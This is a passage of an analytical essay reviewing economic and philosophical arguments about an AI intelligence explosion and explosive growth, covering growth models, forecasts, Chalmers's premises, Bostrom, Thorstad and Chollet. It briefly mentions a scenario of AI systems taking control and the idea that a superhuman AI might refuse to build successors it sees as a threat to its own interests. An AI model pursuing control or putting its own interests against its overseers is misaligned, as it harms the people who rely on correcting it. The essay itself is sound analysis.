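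Cotra thinks it is natural to expect the acceleration to compound, and a simple extrapolation on that basis gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding should be taken seriously, but its details are redacted, and bottlenecks can be hard to see before they slow progress.

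OpenAI's pace would be a good test, because OpenAI has already had its acceleration from reasoning models. If its progress doubles again, Anthropic's late adoption of reasoning models can't explain it. If Anthropic levels off at its new pace and OpenAI doesn't speed up, a one-off rise becomes much more likely.

How much AI help Anthropic needs to maintain its pace would also be informative. In the September calibration, a normal year of algorithmic progress takes a tripling of research effort, so two and a half years' worth in one year would take about 16 times the effort (3 to the power of 2.5). New staff and chips would supply a factor of 3, and AI would have to supply the other factor of about 5. If labour is half of research effort, the uplift from AI would have to become 27 times larger within the year. The uplift reported in polls of Anthropic's staff only tripled between March and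 October, and the two polls aren't really comparable. If progress continues at twice its old pace without an enormous rise in uplift, ideas aren't getting harder to find as quickly as the calibration assumes, and the loop is stronger than it seemed in September.

Companies could also measure directly how much more researchers get done with a more capable model, using a randomised trial as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. If each index point added 5% to research output in one generation of models, 10% in the next and 20% in the one after that, the loop would be on course to sustain itself, whatever had caused the first doubling. The trial should hold spending on AI fixed, because some of the recent uplift may come from using more AI instead of better AI, and companies can't afford to double their use many more times. According to figures that dprkay cites, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's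 researchers were each using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier.

Researchers will need measures other than today's benchmarks, because models score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to improve its score, so an index built on these benchmarks could level off while the acceleration continued.

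## Economists on explosive growth

AI's abilities could explode without explosive economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% a year in rich countries extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, and they have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Other writers treat the two explosions as one event. In *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, Pethokoukis (2026) defines the singularity as a period of economic growth too fast for the intuitions of standard economics.

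Even at a modest-sounding 4.7% growth a year, people would be twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6% they would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas therefore suggest forecasting how rich people will be in 15 years and calculating the growth rate from that. They are responding to technologists such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has spoken of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has spoken of 30% or more.

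### When machines do all the work

Standard growth theory doesn't rule out explosive growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) describe two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

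A Type I explosion can follow if machines do every task in producing goods. Output then depends only on how many machines there are and how productive they are:

growth of output = g + s × A − δ

Here A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, g is the rate at which A improves, s is the share of output that people reinvest, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $40 of output a year, people reinvest a quarter of it, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines grows by $10 minus $5, or 5% a year. If better technology doubles A, the same machines produce $80, reinvestment rises to $20, and the stock grows by 15% a year. In today's economy, extra machines add less and less output because there aren't enough workers to go with them, but machines that replace the workers remove that limit.

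A Type II explosion can happen even if people still make all the goods, as long as machines do all the research. Better ideas raise output, some of the extra output pays for more research machines, and those machines find more ideas. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if a fixed number of research machines adds more to technology per year as technology improves. In the growth equation for AI software, this condition means that β is below 1 when there is no duplicated effort.

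If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is exactly 1, a singularity can occur without full automation, as long as machines do enough of the tasks. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate. A singularity then occurs if doubling the level of technology raises the output of the same machines and workers by more than about 41%. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the paper credits Philip Trammell with finding an error in the original proof and supplying a correct one. If the elasticity is below 1, however, the tasks left to people prevent a singularity.

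In another example, an AI improves its own intelligence without limit, but output still needs physical work in places such as mines, power plants and factories. Output explodes too if the AI can keep raising the productivity of that work, but the effect on output may be modest if physical productivity has a firm limit.

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own examples, including that good ideas may be running out. AI might solve part of this problem, because human researchers have to spend more and more years learning what is already known, and an AI could absorb far more of it. But if fewer good ideas are left, a better researcher can't increase their number.

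Another objection is that explosive growth could weaken the incentive to innovate. Suppose each invention needs a quick step that machines can do and a slow step that needs human researchers. If the next invention will replace it almost immediately, nobody has much reason to pay for the slow step, and innovation tapers off. This objection applies only while some step still needs people.

### Weak links

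Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones explains this with "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. He thinks AI may well raise growth above the roughly 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

Suppose a sector with 2% of the economy's workers and 2% of its output becomes infinitely productive. It no longer needs its workers, so they move to other sectors, which now have 100 workers for every 98 they had before. If people want goods and services in fixed proportions, total output rises by a factor of 100 ÷ 98, or about 2%. An infinite supply of that sector's product adds nothing more, because people have no use for the extra without more of everything else.

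The table extends the example to larger parts of the economy. It assumes that the remaining work needs people and that workers can change jobs freely. The last column uses the same formula as Tadepalli's ceiling on automated research.

| Share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | Maximum output with fixed proportions | Maximum output with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times today's | 1.04 times today's |
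| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Weak links are therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth by transforming a few industries, but a much weaker one if AI can do nearly everything. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated matters more than automating the first 90%, and automating the last 1% matters most.

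Growth also depends on the speed of automation. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100%, but growth settles at a steady rate. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them become so valuable.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a similarly cautious result in a 2026 model based on past automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that output in the model is 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. In some of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth passes 20% a year and keeps rising, while in others it stays much as it is now.

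Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), reply that AI able to do every task would leave no human weak link. Investment could then add workers, in the form of AI and robots, whereas today it can only add things like factories. Doubling the factories, machines and AI workers would double output even without new ideas, and with better ideas output would more than double. The extra output could then fund a still larger workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and find most of them unlikely to be decisive, though they don't think high confidence in explosive growth is justified. Trammell and Anton Korinek also argue, in their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that growth can speed up greatly when capital replaces labour, because capital can grow much faster than the population.

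One such model is by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. According to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), growth in their model rises to about 18% a year if AI automates all work within 20 years. If automation takes only five years, output doubles every four years. Wages fall by about 85% in the 20-year case, because once machines can do every job, a worker can't earn more than the cost of a machine that does the same job.

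Some weak links might have nothing to do with people. Aghion and colleagues mention power plants, whose efficiency can't rise much further because of thermodynamics. But an economy with enough robots could build twice as many power plants without making any of them more efficient. Growth could then be very fast, though it wouldn't keep accelerating unless something else improved. Land and scarce minerals are harder limits to overcome because robots can't make more of them, and they might matter more as other things become cheap.

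Weak links also limit total growth more than they limit change. Coey (2025) points out that large parts of the economy could change radically, and living standards could rise a great deal, even if workers moved into slow-growing sectors and total growth stagnated. For example, a hundredfold fall in the cost of medical research would greatly benefit patients regardless of its effect on GDP.

### Nordhaus's tests

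In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs of an approaching singularity in national economic statistics. He uses a different model from the weak-link economists. For him, the key question is how well information technology can substitute for other inputs.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more plentiful. Each time effective capital per worker doubles, the ratio of capital's income to workers' income goes up by about 15%. More and more of the economy then grows at capital's pace, so total growth accelerates even though technology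 improves at a constant rate.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model, and four of them failed:

| If a singularity were approaching | What the statistics showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth would accelerate | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income would move towards 100% | It was rising slowly |
| Capital goods would get cheaper very quickly | They did so only slowly, except for computers |
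| The capital stock would grow relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
| Information technology would dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly |
| Wage growth would accelerate | It was slowing |

Even the two successful predictions put the singularity a long way off. For example, if capital received 40% of income and its share rose by half a percentage point a year, the share would take 120 years to reach 100%. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Nordhaus's overall conclusion that there will be no singularity before 2100.

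The tests are good evidence against a gradual singularity driven by ever cheaper computers, but much weaker evidence against one that follows full automation. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, capital's share levels off at about a third while machines take over nearly every task, so the simulated economy would fail Nordhaus's test until the last stage. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the more natural assumption. Above 1, accumulating capital could produce explosive growth without any automation, and that hasn't happened. Nordhaus's statistics also predate companies' use of today's AI.

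### Who would buy all this

Quiggin (2026) argues in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that the outcome depends on how much more computation people buy when it gets cheaper. The usual measure is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The table shows what happens when the price of computation falls by 90%.

| Elasticity of demand | Computation people buy | Total spending on it |
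|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 3 times as much | Falls by about two-thirds |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | About 32 times as much | About triples |

If the elasticity stays above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and the whole economy starts to grow about as fast as computing does. If it is below 1, computing's share shrinks as computing improves. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share has stayed roughly constant. He noticed the effect in 2005, when he could download shelves of books in minutes but waited six weeks for a book to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship.

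Quiggin currently thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. In that case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He adds that nobody can be sure.

One reply is that past demand for computation is a poor guide to demand for AI that can do a lawyer's or a plumber's job. Customers would be buying legal advice and plumbing repairs, on which they already spend far more than on computing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales have grown quickly even as the cost of a given AI task has fallen, which seems to support this reply. But customers are responding to new abilities as well as lower prices, so the growth doesn't show how elastic demand is.

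A broader objection is that extra output needs buyers. The economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs, and that few studies of AI address what its higher productivity will be for. She cites Anthropic's economic scenarios, in which annual growth ranges from 2.4% to an "extreme" 15.4%. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 12% overall and 18% among cognitive workers. For comparison, broadband internet added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s.

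People without jobs would have less to spend, but the machines' owners could still buy more machines, and investment counts towards GDP. An economy could grow quickly for years by building robots, chips and power plants. But investors would eventually want something in return. Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth include buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it.

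Some economists also doubt that people would keep spending most of their money on what machines make. Some services, perhaps including concerts and childcare, are valuable partly because a person provides them. If people spent most of their income on such services, growth would slow even if machines could do everything else for almost nothing. I expect this weak link to last longest, because better technology doesn't remove it. Still, nobody knows how much people would pay for a human teacher if the AI teacher were free and much better.

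### The pace of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that how fast people adopt AI will matter more than how fast companies invent it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species whose abilities alone determine the outcome.

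They have some historical support. Cunningham cites one estimate that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, and another that productivity booms usually start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted it. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories around many small motors.

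AI might spread faster because it could help with the redesign. An AI worker could also use the same email, documents and software as the person it replaced, so a company wouldn't have to rebuild its offices first. New companies run mostly by AI could take customers from older ones that were slow to change. But AI can't easily speed up a court, a licensing board or a union negotiation, and hospitals have good reason to test a system before trusting it with patients.

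An AI company can also adopt its own models as soon as they work. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop those models from speeding up AI research, unless the company ran short of money or chips. If research did speed up this way, AI's abilities would run far ahead of its economic effects for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, like Moll and Imas's, is more persuasive about the next decade than about the next century. Moll and Imas say explicitly that they aren't arguing about 2080 or 2100.

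### Forecasts from 0.07% to 30%

Cunningham collected forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. The highest, from Epoch AI's GATE model, is more than 400 times the lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Goldman Sachs's forecast falls between them.

| Forecast | What AI automates | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 4.6% of tasks within 10 years | 0.07 points |
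| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Up to a quarter of current work | 1.5 points |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Everything within 20 years | About 18 points |
| GATE (2025) | Most tasks within two decades | About 30 points |

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

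Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumes that automating a task saves 27% of its labour costs. If labour makes up a bit under 60% of all costs, the total saving is about 0.7% of costs over ten years.

But assumptions about the economy matter too. If AI delivered the same saving on every task instead of 4.6% of them, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of about 15% over ten years, or roughly 1.5% a year, still far below 18% or 30%. His method counts lower costs on existing tasks. Korinek and Suh also count what happens when machines replace scarce workers and the economy keeps building more machines, and GATE adds the effect of research. Even so, Erdil, GATE's lead author, says he doesn't expect average growth of 30%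 in the United States over the next ten years.

Surveys can separate the two sources of disagreement better than models can. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%, compared with typical medium-run forecasts of 2.0%. This was true even of AI company employees, so the insiders who publish forecasts of 15% or 30% may be unusual among their colleagues.

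According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could raise growth considerably. Their caution about explosive growth therefore comes partly from doubting that such AI will arrive soon, and partly from doubting that large advances short of it would change growth much.

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes attempts to settle the argument. In a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median was initially 5% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. The organisers rewarded them for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the experts'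 was still 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge.

According to the essay, the debates fail because the arguments on both sides are weak. Economic models give explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, and no data can yet show which assumptions are right. People therefore fall back on beliefs they have built up over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI. I find this convincing. Coey gives a more specific reason, that economists treat weak links as a serious constraint. The two explanations fit together, because someone who has spent a career studying slow, steady growth will naturally expect another bottleneck to appear.

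### AI in the growth statistics so far

The growth statistics don't yet show an explosion. Noah Smith, an economics writer, wrote in the newsletter Noahpinion in 2026 that there was a huge boom in data centres and most people used AI every day, but productivity growth was decent rather than amazing and employment hadn't changed much. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expects little more from the next decade. Its central forecast, reported in Thornhill's *Who's right about AI*, is that AI might bring growth in US output per person to 2.1% a year for ten years.

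GDP statistics may overstate or understate AI's contribution to growth. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP counts the large sums companies spend on data centres, which can overstate AI's immediate contribution. GDP can also understate it, because companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense instead of an investment, even if they will use the model for years, and because some of the wider gains in productivity can go unmeasured. A fall in data-centre construction could therefore lower measured growth even as AI became more useful to the rest of the economy.

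Productivity growth at businesses that use AI would be more informative than total GDP. It would also help to know whether the gains are spreading to work that AI does badly, such as construction and nursing. Rapid gains confined to software would fit the weak-link view. Ordinary growth in 2026 is only slight evidence against the full-automation models, because people still do most of the work.

### Danger without an explosion

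In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that debates about AI safety should focus so heavily on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. The essay reviews arguments on both sides, including one by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. This is consistent with Imas's view that AI's abilities are exploding, because companies can make fast progress for a while by spending much more.

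The dangers of AI may not depend on who is right about explosive growth. An AI that could help a terrorist make a pathogen would be dangerous whether it took one year or ten to build, and whether the economy was growing at 2% or 20%. Cotra's scenario in which AI systems take control while still relying on people for physical work doesn't require explosive growth either. Such growth would make these dangers harder to handle, mainly by leaving less time to notice and fix mistakes.

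Serious harm from AI could keep growth low. One of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth is that there are no destructive AI-driven cyber incidents. The Dallas Fed's scenarios include human extinction, which Thornhill notes would reduce GDP to zero.

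## Philosophers on the argument for an intelligence explosion

Much of the philosophical debate about whether to expect an intelligence explosion starts from David Chalmers's paper *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers split Good's argument into separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of AI. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

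1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would be a defeater.

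In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The argument could therefore succeed even if every forecast of superintelligence in the next 20 years is wrong. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it by 2040.

Two years later Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in a second paper, also called *The Singularity*. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, partly because human IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this trend would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but not people as far beyond present humans as humans are beyond mice.

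Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings in a computer. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because our own existence doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wondered about it would be living on such a planet. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role in 2012.

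The second premise depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't produce a genius just by getting better at it. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, which counts in favour of the premise.

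### The proportionality thesis

Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. That premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose the best AI that people can build is 10% more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, this AI is also 10% better than people at designing AI, so the best system it can design is 10% more intelligent than it is. If the pattern continues, the 49th generation is over 100 times as intelligent as people are. The thesis fills the gap in Good's argument by ruling out gains that keep shrinking.

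The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. But it needs a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. IQ isn't such a scale, because it ranks people against each other, and a score of 110 doesn't mean 10% more intelligence than a score of 100. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He asks for a scale that fits our intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions come from comparing people and animals, and they are of little help in judging minds far beyond our own.

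A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks pointed out that Good's reasoning seems to apply to teaching too. Suppose we train a "superteacher", who is better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers takes the parody seriously, but he doubts that ordinary training could produce a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better. Human brains also have limited capacity, so the proportionality thesis is probably false for teaching. AI designers can change the "brain" itself, but the parody shows that Good's conclusion depends on the thesis, which is a separate factual claim.

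### The obstacles Chalmers allows for

Chalmers lists six ways an intelligence explosion might fail to happen. The first three concern whether intelligence can amplify itself, and the fourth concerns whether other abilities would grow along with it. The last two are defeaters, conditions that would keep systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones.

| Obstacle | What it would mean | Chalmers's answer |
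|---|---|---|
| Limits on intelligence | People are already close to the maximum | Evolution is unlikely to have come so close to it |
| No takeoff | Better minds are possible, but people can't build them | People can already write programs, and could probably copy and improve on brains |
| Diminishing returns | Each gain leads to a smaller one | Small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to the result |
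| Weak correlation | AI gets better at designing AI, but not at things like science | It could still design other systems that are good at those things |
| Bad circumstances | A disaster or a shortage of energy stops progress | Disaster is possible, but energy should last for many generations of AI+ |
| Lack of motivation | People or AIs choose not to build better AI | This is the likeliest defeater, but far from certain |

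When Chalmers discussed the last obstacle with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. AI+ might also decline to create successors, either because people designed it that way or because it saw successors as a threat to its own interests.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same dispute in terms of speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

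rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort each extra unit of intelligence takes. If AI supplies all the effort, and twice the intelligence means twice the effort, the outcome depends on recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | Growth of intelligence |
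|---|---|
| Doubles | The same amount every year |
| Stays the same | The same percentage every year |
| Halves | Faster and faster, reaching infinity at a finite date |

*Superintelligence 6*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, says Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall and effort to rise sharply after a "crossover" point, when the AI starts to supply most of the effort. He concludes that intelligence will probably take off over minutes, hours or days, or over months or years, but he doesn't rule out a slower takeoff. *Superintelligence 6* disputes this argument. In Bostrom's most dramatic model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

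Recalcitrance can halve with each doubling only if improvement becomes easier as AI gets better. Bostrom supports this with the history of computing. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, the same effort adds one unit in the first period, two in the second and four in the third. Each unit therefore takes half as much effort as it did a period earlier.

### Thorstad's case for slower growth

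Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence. His target is the third premise, or more exactly the claim that AI's intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons for doubt. One is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The other four are reasons to expect growth to slow:

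- **Good ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and points out that better fishermen don't put any fish back.
- **One bottleneck is enough.** A single step that stays slow holds back the whole process, like a weak link in the economy.
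- **Physics sets limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Computing power for chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting has grown exponentially, while performance has improved by only about the same amount each year.

The first three of these make it nearly certain that growth would slow eventually, but AI could be far more capable than humans by then. Even if ideas get harder to find, automated research needn't slow while the returns to research are above 1. Thorstad accepts that this difficulty may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know now.

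The fourth depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers warned. Chess players usually measure strength by Elo rating, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad asks defenders to name a measure on which AI has consistently improved exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. It meets his challenge but doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows whether an AI with twice the time horizon is twice as good at designing AI.

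Thorstad then argues that the existing defences are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms are fair. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability alone, but then it's no longer obvious that Turing was only somewhat better than an average person.

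Bostrom offers more detail, but Thorstad finds most of it irrelevant. He accepts that AI may well improve through faster hardware or by absorbing the entire Library of Congress, which humanity already has, but thinks neither gives much reason to expect superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough to produce superintelligence. Thorstad grants that this is possible but says it mostly restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

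Thorstad also rejects Bostrom's reading of the history of computing, for two reasons. First, research effort wasn't constant, since doubling the capacity of chips took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Second, more transistors don't mean proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

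The first correction matters less than it seems, because recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. If capacity doubled every two years, it grew about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while effort grew only 18-fold. Each extra unit of capacity therefore took about 1/165,000 as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. If AI's research ability kept pace with capacity, growth would still be faster than exponential. Thorstad's second correction is much more damaging. If intelligence rose by the same amount each year while effort grew 18-fold, recalcitrance also rose 18-fold, and Bostrom's formula no longer gives an explosion.

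### Chollet's brain in a jar

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different argument against the third premise in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of the idea of an intelligence explosion, answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that intelligence is part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak normally. Improving only the brain is therefore like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Chollet adds that it took a civilisation to develop AI, so no AI could design a better one alone.

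Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but says this doesn't mean it needs much. The program AlphaGo Zero played against itself for three days and surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He also doubts that one mind always struggles to match a group, because the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. And if Chollet's argument showed that AI can't far surpass people, it would also seem to show that people can't far surpass chimpanzees.

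The comparison with chimpanzees is a good answer to the claim that human intelligence is close to a limit. AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example. Go has fixed rules, so a computer can play millions of games without waiting for the outside world, whereas AI researchers have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, suggesting that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold if their computers stayed the same.

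Newer evidence partly supports Chollet. Zhang and colleagues report that language models often can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes get worse when they try. Even systems that rewrite their own code rely on outside tests to tell which changes helped. Training models on the output of earlier models can also gradually make the new models' output less varied, a problem known as model collapse.

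But an AI doesn't have to improve in isolation. Earlier critics stressed the importance of bodies and culture, and Chalmers replied that AI could have both, for example in robots surrounded by other intelligent systems. Chollet's argument is a good reason to study how a whole AI company improves, not just its models, but it doesn't show that the improvement will be slow.

In a later interview on the AI Podcast (*François Chollet*), Chollet says recursive self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck. His main example is science. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though scientists' tools kept improving. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single unified AI. Thousands of AI agents working together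 might still develop something like a bureaucracy.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Chalmers's second and third premises assume that we can rank minds by intelligence. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom The New Atlantis quotes, asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to combine them into one score. Without such a score, intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow exponentially.

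Suppose an AI becomes 100 times as good at programming but only 1.1 times as good at managing people. The ordinary average of the two gains is about 50-fold. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal percentage gains, is about 10-fold. If we judge the AI by its weakest ability, it has barely improved. Whether its "intelligence" has exploded depends on which measure we use.

Chalmers anticipated this objection and offered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. This version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability we care about that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can always build proportionately better programmers, programming ability explodes, and scientific reasoning explodes with it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any human measure of intelligence would be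 too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

This version survives the objection, but it depends much more on the correlation between abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", meaning superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. If they are right, AI research could speed itself up without producing anything that surpasses people in all areas.

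The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers's 2010 paper defines them, but only by comparing amounts of intelligence, so it won't satisfy anyone who doubts that intelligence comes in amounts.

### From intelligence to power

More intelligence might not bring proportionately more power. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this with an agent that learns through experiments. With probability s, its skill, it picks the most useful experiment available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction q of the experiments are useful. So:

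chance of picking a useful experiment = s + (1 − s) × q

If one experiment in ten is useful, an agent with a skill of 0.9 picks a useful one 91% of the time, and an agent with a skill of 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The better agent learns about 4.8 times as fast. This speed ratio grows as useful experiments get rarer, but it never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two skills.

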